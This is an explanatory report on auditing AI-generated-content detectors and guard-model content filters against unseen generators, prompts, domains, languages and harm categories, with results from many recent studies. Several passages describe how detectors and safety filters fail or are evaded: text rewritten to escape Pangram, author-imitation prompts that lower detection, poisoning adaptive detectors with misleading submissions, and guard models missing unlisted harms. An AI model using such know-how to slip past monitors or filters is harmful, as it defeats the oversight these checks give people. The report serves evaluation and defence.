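The bottom row is the best guide to performance on unseen generators, since Reagvis Labs trained only on the official set. Its AUC of 0.945 is good, but the detector could still have a serious gap. The pooled AUC is an average over all the AI images, so a detector that was perfect on most generators and at chance on the rest would score 0.945 if the rest produced 11% of those images (0.055 / 0.5). For the winner, the same calculation gives 0.5%.

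Shallow Real's result is perhaps the most encouraging. Its detector came within 0.002 of the winner on unaltered images. Ren and colleagues date the Community Forensics dataset to 2024 and say it covers about 4,800 generators. If the team used that version, its detector had no examples from the newest commercial models.

Distortion removed much of that advantage, and it has weakened detectors in other tests too. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset built to study hard cases, distortion cut the average AUC of detectors tuned on the dataset from 0.87 to 0.65, and that of off-the-shelf detectors from 0.72 to 0.54. An auditor should therefore test each generator with both original files and copies that have passed through ordinary apps, because a detector that fails only on the copies needs different training from one that fails on both.

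The competition measured only AUC, so its results don't show how many AI images the detectors would catch at a fixed threshold. Thakur and colleagues' CLIP detector had an AUC of 0.97 but missed 43% of the images. The leading teams' detectors may do much better, but a customer can't tell without their recall at a stated false-positive rate.

### How far broader training data helps

The clearest evidence that training data affects accuracy comes from comparing versions of the same detector trained on different data. Ren and colleagues tested three versions of a detector called AIDE on a dataset of images from 46 generators. Accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points between the best and worst versions, and the worst was trained only on ProGAN. Community-Forensics, which performed best overall in the study, was trained on images from many generators, but it also combines five models, so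 its lead can't be attributed to training data alone.

More generators are not automatically better, though. *SSAFE* (2026) trained one detector on four datasets and tested each version on recent and older generators.

| Training data | Images | Generators | Score, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Score, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Score, GPT-Image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 2 | 90% | 69% | 73% |
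| OpenFake | 50,000 | 35 | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| Universal | 50,000 | 28 | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| Curated | 10,000 | 8 | 98% | 99% | 94% |

The largest dataset had only two generators and gave the worst results on the two newer models. The dataset with the most generators gave the worst result on the oldest model. A dataset of ten thousand images from eight well-chosen generators did about as well as any. Some test generators may also have been in the training data, which would favour the broader datasets. The table is therefore stronger evidence that size alone doesn't help than that including more generators improves detection on unseen ones.

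Retraining can also make a detector worse at what it did before. The table gives the accuracy that *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* reports for three detectors, as released and after retraining on data that included none of the 33 test generators.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 82% → 71% | 45% → 64% | 41% → 66% |
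| SPAI | 85% → 61% | 71% → 69% | 63% → 64% |
| B-Free | 99% → 95% | 60% → 63% | 76% → 71% |

RINE improved greatly on the two recent generators, while the other two detectors barely changed or got worse. All three lost accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.3. Old images stay in circulation, so after each update an auditor should repeat the tests on older generators as well as run new tests.

High scores after retraining often come from tests on generators that the detector has now seen. *SciFigDetect* reports that the best detector reached 95.6% after training on scientific figures from several generators, but warns that this is an improvement on seen generators and that new ones may still cause trouble. Jiang and colleagues found that adding images from Qwen-Image to the training data helped many detectors on their benchmark, which includes a later version of Qwen-Image. Part of that gain may come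 from the similarity between the two versions.

Some evidence suggests that narrow training can work. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on ProGAN images averaged 97.3% accuracy on the benchmark that grew out of Ojha and colleagues' work. This is a real advance over the 2023 results, which also came from training only on ProGAN. But the benchmark's generators are old, so a high score is weak evidence that the detector would work on those of 2026.

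Another approach trains on no AI-generated images. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, built a model that predicts each pixel of a real image from its surroundings. Their detector measures how far a new image departs from that model's predictions. Because it never learns the traces of particular generators, it can't overfit to them as the ProGAN detector did.

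Detectors that aren't trained on fakes still vary in accuracy from one generator to another. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that one such detector, HFI, had an AUC of 0.95 on BigGAN but 0.58 on Midjourney. Another, RIGID, scored 0.35 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in one dataset, which means that it usually rated an AI image as less suspicious than a genuine one. The paper's own method scored 0.80 to 0.87 on the five generators in that dataset. A detector therefore still needs testing on each generator, even if its vendor claims that it "needs no training on fakes".

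Developers who depend on examples from a generator can't collect any until it is available. *Fleet* (2026) proposes adapting detectors with only a few examples, which could shorten the delay before an update. The delay is also worth measuring in an audit. If a detector's recall on each new generator starts at 50% and reaches 90% after an update three months later, a customer can plan for three months of weak coverage after every major release.

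### Video and speech

Test results for image detectors don't reliably predict how well video detectors will work. Many video detectors look for a face that software has replaced or altered in an otherwise unchanged scene. A text-to-video generator makes the entire scene, so a detector that looks for a seam around the face may find nothing.

*When Detectors Forget Forensics* reports results for face forgeries from datasets other than the training one. F3Net, a detector from 2020, averaged an AUC of 0.78 on four of them. A detector built on CLIP averaged 0.88 on five, ranging from 0.83 to 0.93. A new dataset brings new people, cameras and compression along with new forgery methods, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the new methods. They also don't measure recall on fully generated video.

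For a claim about how well a video detector works on new generators, the sample size that matters is the number of generators tested. A test with 100 ten-second clips from one generator, at 30 frames a second, has 30,000 frames, but most frames within a clip are nearly identical and the test still covers only one generator. The scoring unit also affects the result. The same CLIP-based approach averaged 0.84 when scored by frame and 0.88 when scored by video, so two detectors can be compared only if both are scored by the same unit.

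For speech, the auditor should hold out text-to-speech and voice-cloning systems, and match the speakers, sentences and recording quality across the genuine and synthetic recordings. If the genuine recordings came from telephone calls and the synthetic ones straight from a computer, a detector could separate them by line noise alone. The simplest precaution is to have each system read the same sentences as the genuine speakers, in their voices and with their consent, and to send all the recordings through the same telephone line.

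The image results don't measure error rates for speech detectors. *DetectZoo* offers audio detectors in the same toolkit as image and text detectors, which makes it easier to run several on one set of recordings. The arithmetic is the same as for images. A vendor whose speech detector passed tests on ten randomly chosen voice systems has ruled out a failure rate above 26%. A bank that wants to rule out a failure rate above 5% would need the detector to pass on 59.

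## Testing text detectors on new language models

Text detectors need the same held-out tests as image detectors, but they also need to be tested on a range of writing styles. A detector may recognise a language model's ordinary prose but miss text the model writes when a user asks for a less ordinary style.

### How text detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is to a *reference model*, a language model that it uses only for scoring. Language models tend to choose likely next words, so AI text usually looks more predictable to another model than human text does. The detector

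1. splits the text into tokens;
2. takes the reference model's probability for each token, given the tokens before it;
3. combines the probabilities into a single score, the *perplexity*;
4. labels the text AI if the perplexity is below a threshold.

David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, gives the perplexity of a text with *N* tokens as

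exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*),

where *p* is the probability of each token in turn. This is the same as multiplying the probabilities together and raising the product to the power −1/*N*.

In an invented example, the reference model assigns the five words of "The cat sleeps at noon" probabilities of 0.2, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.00001, so the perplexity is 0.00001^(−1/5) = 10. A detector that flags text with a perplexity below 15 would flag the sentence. The table shows the effect of changing one probability at a time.

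| Sentence | Changed probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps at noon | None | 10 |
| The cat dozes at noon | "dozes": 0.001 | 25 |
| The capybara sleeps at noon | "capybara": 0.00001 | 40 |
| The capybara sleeps at noon, scored together with its prompt | "capybara": 0.5 | 4.6 |

A newer model might write "dozes" where the reference model would predict "sleeps", and the detector would then miss the sentence. An unusual subject has a similar effect. If a user asks for a sentence about a capybara, the word is predictable from the prompt, but the detector has only the sentence, where the word is improbable. *SENTRA* (Plyler, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the name "capybara problem" to the researchers who developed Binoculars, a detector that tries to correct for it. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity by a second figure, which measures how surprising one model's predictions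 are to a similar model. An unusual subject should raise both figures, so their ratio should change less than the perplexity alone.

In a text of several hundred words, one odd word has little effect on the average, but a specialised subject or a model with different writing patterns can shift it.

The other kind of detector is a classifier trained on labelled human and AI texts. Research versions often start from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. A classifier can learn far more than a single score captures, but Plyler and colleagues warn that such classifiers tend to overfit to the particular words in their training texts. Their detector, SENTRA, combines the two approaches by training a classifier on the sequence of token probabilities. Among commercial tools, GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text, while Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers,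 according to Epoch AI.

### Changing one thing at a time

A failed test on new text can have at least three causes: the model, the prompt or the *domain*, meaning the subject and type of writing. To tell them apart, an auditor can start from text like the detector's training data and change one of the three at a time. In an invented example, a detector trained on news articles that model A wrote from plain prompts gives these results at a fixed threshold:

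| Model | Prompt | Domain | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | News | 97% | 1% |
| B | Plain | News | 94% | 1% |
| A | Imitate an author | News | 62% | 1% |
| A | Plain | Product reviews | 96% | 14% |

Changing the prompt causes most of the misses, and changing the domain causes the false positives. An auditor who changed the model, prompt and domain all at once would see both problems but couldn't tell what caused either. The auditor has to measure the false-positive rate again only when the domain changes, because only a new domain brings new human texts.

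*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) reports a large test of this kind. The researchers took 3,000 human texts from each of four collections: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven open models wrote a counterpart to every text under each of six prompting strategies, which produced 504,000 AI texts. The researchers asked for matching lengths and removed giveaways such as "Certainly!", headings and bullet points. They used two detector designs and trained a separate detector for each combination of model, prompt and collection.

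The detectors were almost perfect on text like their training data. Changing the prompt reduced accuracy most, to between 80% and 89%, when the new prompt or the one used in training included three human texts from the same collection. Other prompt changes had fairly minor effects. Detectors trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama, but most other changes of model had smaller effects. Changing the domain caused the largest drop overall. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

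To look for causes, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features of the language, such as verb tense and pronoun use. For each feature, they checked whether accuracy depended on how much the difference between human and AI text had shifted from training to test. When the detectors were tested on a different model's text, accuracy correlated most strongly with the shift in past-tense verbs for one detector design (0.42) and in the pronoun "it" for the other (0.39), so two detectors trained on the same texts can apparently rely on different clues. The higher correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy (0.416²).

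Training on abstracts produced the worst failure, and the explanation for it is the weakest. The researchers suggest that abstracts make poor training data because they contain so many passive verbs, but the correlation behind this is about 0.3. After they corrected for testing 80 features at once, no feature was significantly related to accuracy across domains. They also stress that their correlations do not establish causes. A direct test would be to rewrite the same texts with fewer passive verbs and run the detector again.

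### When a detector mistakes people for machines

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately measured the misses and false alarms that a new domain produces. They trained a RoBERTa detector on nine domains at a time from MAGE, a ten-domain collection that includes text from 27 models, and tested it on the remaining domain.

The detector gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts from the held-out domains (60%) a probability of at least 95% of being AI. Nearly all its classifications were confident, and about 31% of the confident ones were wrong. That makes roughly 3,080 confident errors among 10,000 texts, nearly all of them on human texts. The detector must therefore have identified almost all the AI texts, so its recall alone would have made it look excellent.

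Ojha and colleagues found the reverse for images, where the detector labelled unfamiliar AI pictures as real. So an auditor can't assume a detector will fail in the safer direction.

At a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of human texts, recall on the held-out domains averaged 59% and ranged from 27% to 87%, compared with an average of 80% for a detector trained on all ten domains. The AUC on the held-out domains still averaged 0.93. Another of the researchers' detectors had an AUC of 0.92 but a recall of 4% on a collection of academic writing. AUC can be high when recall is low because a small group of human texts with very high scores barely lowers the AUC. If 2% of human texts score higher than nearly every AI text, a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts must also be higher than nearly all the AI texts' scores.

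Training on several collections together helped, but recall on a new collection stayed far below recall on familiar ones. Shen and colleagues also found that their plain RoBERTa detector matched or beat most of the specialised detectors that other researchers had published with their own test sets. Some of those specialised detectors had been compared only with a 2019 GPT-2 detector that nobody had retrained. A buyer should ask whether a "better than existing methods" claim rests on such a comparison.

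### New generations of models

David examined how well detectors transfer across several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Binoculars failed on the newer ones. Detectors trained on one model's output kept high recall for that model, but transfer between two generations could be better in one direction than in the other. Auditors should therefore test detectors trained on older models' output against newer models, since that is the direction that matters in practice.

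In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven open detectors, including Binoculars, on unseen models and domains. The detectors performed poorly at a fixed false-positive rate.

David criticises many tests at very low false-positive rates for using too few human texts. At a true rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 human texts would contain one false alarm on average, with a 37% chance of none (0.999^1000). A threshold set on such a sample depends on one or two texts. He also found that extra training on the hardest cases, such as human texts that look AI-generated, combined with recalibration, cut the false-positive rate from about 1% to as little as 0.25% while recall stayed at 90%.

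Commercial detectors can also miss text from newly released models. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts written from plain prompts by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. Pangram labelled only 34% of them as AI or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Its performance improved significantly with version 3.3.2 in May, so the gap lasted about two months.

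Pangram's own test at the time measured 99.5% recall on GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but suggest that text length and their own choice of prompt and data may have contributed. If so, Pangram's figure was accurate for the texts it tested but a poor estimate of recall on scientific abstracts.

### Commercial detectors on plain and imitated text

Current commercial detectors do very well on ordinary AI text. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram all did at least reasonably well in a test on medium-length and long passages but lost accuracy below 50 words. Pangram's error rates on the longer passages were almost zero, according to the technology news site The Decoder. An open-source RoBERTa detector's accuracy was often close to chance. The problem was probably outdated training rather than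 the design, since Shen and colleagues got excellent results from RoBERTa after training it on suitable data.

Epoch AI tested the same three commercial tools in June 2026. Its researchers collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. They showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. For comparison, each model also wrote on the same topic from a prompt of a few words. This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain texts.

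| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

On average, the tools missed about 13% of the imitations and 0.3% of the plain texts. Both sets used the same models and topics, so the difference comes from the prompt. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that prompts with several human examples are the hardest for detectors.

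All three tools did worst on scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations (48%), although with so few texts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 65%. The tools missed only 1% to 5% of fiction imitations. Epoch AI counted verdicts of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

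Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on the 495 passages, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that their false-alarm rates are zero. Even if the passages were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the passages came from only 99 authors, and a detector that flags one passage by an author may be more likely to flag the others.

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, where it flagged 10% of human passages as AI-written. In an earlier test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, Originality.ai reliably recognised human writing, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. The two results suggest that a detector that raises no false alarms on one set of human texts may still raise them on another.

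The results for Pangram show how much the conditions matter even for one product.

| AI text | Source | Share Pangram caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, three models | Epoch AI | 100% |
| The same models imitating an author | Epoch AI | 90% |
| Abstracts by gpt-oss-120b, plain prompt | Ren and colleagues | 96% |
| Abstracts by GPT-5.4 soon after its release, plain prompt | Ren and colleagues | 34% |
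| Abstracts by gpt-oss-120b, rewritten to escape Pangram | Ren and colleagues | 27% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the texts differ in length and the two groups score partial verdicts differently. Still, the high figures all come from plain prompts and models the vendor probably had time to prepare for. A new model or a prompt designed to change the style removes one of those advantages. A school that mostly receives unedited chatbot answers can expect results near the top of the table, but a journal screening abstracts from the newest models may get worse results.

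### Adapting a detector while it is in use

A vendor normally has to collect labelled examples from a new model before it can retrain its detector. *Test-time adaptation* instead updates the detector with the unlabelled texts that users submit. This relies on the fact that AI texts tend to resemble one another, which a detector can't use if it judges each text alone.

The main method that Ren and colleagues tested starts with a set of texts known to be human and a new batch of unknown texts:

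1. The detector scores both sets for how human they look.
2. It estimates the human share of the batch from the highest scores. If 30% of the known human texts score above some cut-off and 12% of the batch does, and no AI text scores that high, then 0.12 / 0.30 = 40% of the batch is human.
3. It sets aside the most human-looking 40% of the batch and treats the other 60% as examples of AI text.
4. It retrains on these examples and the known human texts, then repeats the process.

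The researchers compared an adapted detector with an ordinary one over three rounds. In each round, the AI text had been rewritten to escape an earlier detector. In the last round, the adapted detector caught 99% of AI sentences and the ordinary one caught 49%. Adaptation also kept recall high when the text came from a model missing from the labelled training data. An ordinary detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b.

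Despite these gains, the adapted detector still flags too many human sentences to be safe for accusing individuals. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on AI and human sentences, was 94.4% in the last round. It caught 99% of AI sentences, so it recognised 89.8% of human ones (2 × 94.4 − 99) and wrongly flagged about 10%. The ordinary detector wrongly flagged about as many. Pangram made practically no false alarms in the study's main comparison, though it judged whole abstracts, which are easier to classify than single sentences.

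Human writing changes too, and this may be the harder problem. Few texts written since 2022 are certain to be human, so developers train detectors on increasingly old examples. Ren and colleagues measured the effect by training detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and testing them on abstracts up to 2020, before AI writing was common. The ordinary detector's false-positive rate rose from 14% to 27%. The rate stayed at about 10% for an adapted version trained on known AI texts and an unlabelled mixture from each test year.

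Old training data can also distort estimates of how much AI text there is. A widely used method for estimating the AI share of scientific writing, trained on 2010 data, gave a figure of 15% for sentences in 2020 abstracts, when the true share was close to zero. An auditor who calculated a detector's coverage as a share of such an estimate would count thousands of human sentences as AI text the detector missed.

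The proof that the main adaptation method works assumes that human texts in the batch resemble the known human ones. If a school's students write in a style that the known texts lack, the detector could learn to treat that style as a sign of AI. The researchers also warn that someone could submit misleading texts to corrupt the updates. Their version that best handled changes in human writing was worse at detecting AI text.

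The more alike human and AI writing are, the less accurately any detector can tell them apart. Ren and colleagues give the highest possible balanced accuracy as (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* measures the difference between human and AI writing, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If *d* fell to 0.6, the best possible detector would reach only 80%. In their experiments, human and AI writing were still almost completely separable.

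A less ambitious approach uses a few labelled texts from the new domain. Shen and colleagues adapted their detector with ten human and ten AI texts from each held-out domain, then combined the adapted detector's scores with the original's. At a false-positive rate of 1%, average recall rose from 59% to 69%. Recall improved in nine of the ten domains and fell slightly in the other. A newspaper or university that has kept its older work could easily gather twenty labelled texts, but the combined detector still missed an average of 31% of AI texts.

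An adaptive detector needs repeated audits because it keeps changing. Once a new model's texts have entered the batch, the detector's recall on that model no longer measures performance on an unseen generator. The auditor should record recall before and after each update, and each time rerun the detector on a fixed set of verified human texts, including recent ones and some from unfamiliar domains. If the false-positive rate on that set rises, the operator can restore the previous version and review any texts the new one flagged.

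## Testing content filters on harms outside their categories

Unlike a detector, a content filter can miss a harmful item simply because nobody put that harm on its list.

### From a written list to a decision

Developers usually build a filter in four steps:

1. They write a policy that defines each category of harm.
2. People or other models label examples under that policy.
3. The developers train a classifier that gives each item a score for each category.
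4. They choose a threshold for each category, and the filter flags an item if any score passes its threshold.

Training a content filter takes thousands of labelled examples, and changing its policy usually means retraining it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Filters that protect a chatbot, often called *guard models*, check the user's request and then the chatbot's reply.

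A hypothetical filter has two categories, hate and self-harm, each with a threshold of 0.5. An advertisement for forged prescriptions scores 0.02 for hate and 0.08 for self-harm, so it passes. Lowering the thresholds enough to catch it would also flag many harmless posts, because neither score measures fraud.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter whose users choose the active categories and the sensitivity for each request. Two customers of the same filter can therefore have different coverage, so an auditor should record the settings along with the results.

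### Why a harmful item passes

Some harms fall outside a content filter's categories. Google's guard model ShieldGemma-9B was trained on four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a request that ShieldGemma-9B failed to flag, asking how to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent. The test set classes this as criminal planning, which the four categories don't cover.

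A category can also be too narrow. If a policy covers only threats against a named person, a threat against "everyone who works at the clinic" falls outside it. Labellers who follow the policy will mark such posts as harmless, so collecting more examples under the same definition would only reinforce the gap.

In other cases, the list covers the harm, but the training data has no examples in the right language or format. A filter trained on English chat may miss the same threat in Yoruba or in a log of an AI agent's actions.

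An auditor can tell these causes apart by rewriting a missed item as plain English chat. If the filter now flags it, the language or format was probably the problem. If the filter still misses it, the auditor should check whether any definition in the policy covers it. If one does, the classifier has made an ordinary error on a listed harm.

Filters can make many errors even on harms they cover. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation system had a precision of 98.2% on sexually explicit AI images but a recall of 30.4%. On images with stereotypes, OpenAI's system, Amazon's Rekognition and ShieldGemma all had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.49, about the same as guessing. Changing the threshold can't fix that, and similar results would be expected from filters that had never learned to score stereotypes.

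### Comparing the list with another

The easiest test, which needs no data, is to compare the filter's categories with a published list and mark any without a counterpart. The table compares ShieldGemma's four categories with the 11 in *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models. It matches them by name only, so a real audit would also need to compare the definitions.

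| Category in the published list | Closest ShieldGemma category |
|---|---|
| Hate Speech | Hate speech |
| Sexual Content | Sexually explicit information |
| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Cyber, Illegal Activities, Physical Harm, Self-Harm | Dangerous content, perhaps only in part |
| Harm to Minors | Several, perhaps only in part |
| Harmful Manipulation, Integrity & Quality, Privacy | None |

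Three of the 11 categories have no obvious counterpart, and another six are uncertain. The ski-lodge request would probably count as an illegal activity, so the uncertain categories can include real gaps. An auditor should try a few test items from each.

The number of categories a filter seems to miss depends on how the list it is compared with divides up harms. *BELLS-O* rejected some existing lists because they had over 50 categories or left harms out. Others had several entries for cyber-attacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together. Against such a list, a filter that ignored cyber-attacks would seem to have more gaps than one that ignored assault, drug offences and harassment.

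Using a second list reduces this problem. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides one with 11 categories and 28 subcategories, including copyright and animal abuse, which do not appear in any of the *BELLS-O* headings.

### Holding out a category

A developer can estimate how a filter would handle a new harm by pretending that an existing one is new:

1. Choose a category and remove all its examples from the training data, including any filed under other headings.
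2. Train the filter on the rest.
3. Set the threshold so that the filter flags an agreed share of harmless items, such as 1%.
4. Measure recall on the held-out category.
5. Train another filter on all the data and compare its recall at the same false-positive rate.
6. Repeat with other categories.

Suppose a filter catches 88% of fraud when its training data includes fraud and 35% when it doesn't. The developer can then expect it to catch roughly a third of the content in a new harm category that resembles the training categories about as much as fraud does. As with unseen generators, the sample size for this estimate is the number of held-out categories.

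The choice of harmless examples can greatly change the result. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the only harmless examples used to train one version of a guard model were requests containing a word associated with harm. That version gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score close to 1. To keep false alarms down, the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.9995, which reduced recall to 40%, or 18% on outside data. Developers therefore need ordinary traffic in both the training data and the set they use to choose the threshold.

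Customers usually can't retrain a vendor's filter, but some models accept the list of categories as part of their instructions, so a customer can shorten it. Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories at random and asked models whether each unsafe item fitted any of the rest. They scored the answers with *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15 to 43 and GPT-4o mini 32 to 57, because both tended to put items into categories that didn't fit. The researchers' own model, ProGuard-7B, scored 57 to 68.

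ProGuard's lead is less impressive because the researchers had trained it on this task. If half of the items had no matching category, a program that always answered "none fits" would score about 67. Forcing an item into the wrong category does little damage if the filter still blocks it, but it hides a new harm from an operator who later counts blocked items by category.

### Sampling the items that passed

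Comparing lists and holding out categories can test only for harms that somebody has already named. To find others, reviewers need to label a random sample of the items the filter passed. They can count false alarms by checking flagged items, but they can't find misses that way.

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the social network's default moderation service. They reviewed 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and 1,000 random posts. They agreed with 83.7% of the service's labels, but in the random sample they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, which gives a recall of 22%.

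That figure measures human moderators as well as software. The service usually applied its "porn" label within seconds, but the median delay for "rude" was 8.4 days. The recall estimate is less certain than a sample of 1,000 suggests, because it depends only on the harmful posts in the sample. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, so other reviewers might judge some of them differently.

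In a hypothetical example, a filter passes a million items in a week. Reviewers label a random sample of 2,000 and find 6 harmful ones, so about 3,000 of the million are probably harmful (6 / 2,000 × 1,000,000). Four of the six advertise fake medical certificates, which none of the filter's categories cover.

| Harmful items that passed | Found in the sample | Estimate per million | 95% interval |
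|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 3,000 | 1,100–6,500 |
| Fake certificates (unlisted) | 4 | 2,000 | 550–5,100 |
| Listed categories | 2 | 1,000 | 120–3,600 |

If the estimates are right, even a perfect classifier for the listed categories would remove only 1,000 of the 3,000 misses. Adding a category for fake certificates could remove up to 2,000. But the estimates are based on only six items, so the share of misses that are fake certificates could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. Finding four fake certificates among the six is still reason enough to search for more.

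To calculate recall, the auditor also needs to know how many harmful items the filter caught. Suppose it correctly flagged 9,000 that week, all in listed categories. Overall recall is then 9,000 / 12,000, or 75%. Recall is 90% on listed harms and zero on fake certificates, so a vendor that tested only listed harms would report 90%.

Reviewers should be able to mark an item as "harmful, but in no category". If they only apply the filter's own policy, they will pass the fake certificates, as the filter did. A second reviewer should confirm each finding, because if reviewers wrongly marked one harmless item in 1,000, those errors would account for about two of the six findings.

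Random samples often miss rare harms. If one passed item in 10,000 belongs to an unlisted category, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none (0.9999^2000). Reviewers would need about 30,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewing items that scored just below a threshold would take less time, but it mainly finds near misses in listed categories. An unlisted harm may score low in every category, as the forged prescriptions did.

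### Results on unfamiliar categories, policies and languages

Zheng and colleagues tested three established filters on WildGuardTest, a set of prompts that was released after all three and uses a different list of harms. On undisguised prompts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 87, ShieldGemma 60 and OpenAI's Moderation tool 16. A filter can therefore do well on an unfamiliar list of harms, but a buyer can't assume that it will. Strict thresholds may also partly explain the low scores.

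Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guard models with general-purpose language models on the same items from seven benchmarks. The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more of the harmful items outside their documented categories. A low false-alarm rate can therefore make a filter with narrow coverage look better than it is.

Results also vary widely between categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on categories from platforms' official policies and found that the standard deviation of F1 across categories was generally more than 10 points. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B scored between 38 and 78 on seven categories. Much smaller models did poorly on the same three categories, which the paper cites as evidence that the definitions are at fault. This is plausible,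 but some of the small models were trained on a larger model's labels and may have copied its mistakes.

Image filters perform worse when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that QwenGuard scored 84.6 on its own benchmark but 43.6 and 36.0 on others. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that another filter, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, scored 62.5 on one set of policies and 39.5 on a second. The paper's own training data excluded the second set, but both sets could be new to a filter trained elsewhere, so the drop might only mean that the second set is harder.

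A new format can cause a similar drop. *RePolicy* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 12B on six AI agent safety benchmarks, where it averaged 42 and scored 12 on one. Training on more policies may not fix this. *UniGuard* (2026) added safety policies from one benchmark's training set to a small guard model's training data. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but it barely improved on two benchmarks with other formats.

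Language coverage is harder to judge because much of the test data is translated. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) notes that filters often do worse outside English. One benchmark it describes, M-ALERT, has 75,000 prompts but covers only five languages, all European and with plenty of training data. Another, LinguaSafe, covers 12 languages, but native speakers wrote only a fraction of its prompts.

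*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a score of 86.1 on an outside multilingual benchmark, but both the benchmark and the filter's multilingual training data are translations of English material. The score is good evidence that the filter recognises English-language harms in translation, but much weaker evidence that it recognises local slurs or scams with no English equivalent. The same caution applies to *CREST* (2025), a filter trained on translations into 13 languages and meant to work in 100. An auditor should ask native speakers to write part of the test, and should report recall separately for each language.

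### Filters that read a written policy

Some filters take the policy as an input instead of learning a fixed list of categories. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, the customer supplies a policy and an item, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before labeling the item. To add a category, the customer writes a new rule. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk, which is normally the case for a new harm.

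A filter can do better when it is given the right list of harms. When Zheng and colleagues gave their own policy-reading filter, RSafe, the list from WildGuardTest, its F1 on undisguised prompts rose from 85 to 90 without retraining. For its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI tested models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% right, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model that gpt-oss-safeguard was built from. By OpenAI's own figures, the safeguard model improved on its base model but still got more than half of the answers wrong.

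The strongest evidence against these filters comes from *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule that each conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used invented concepts that no model could have learned in training. The table shows how often the model's list was exactly right.

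| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

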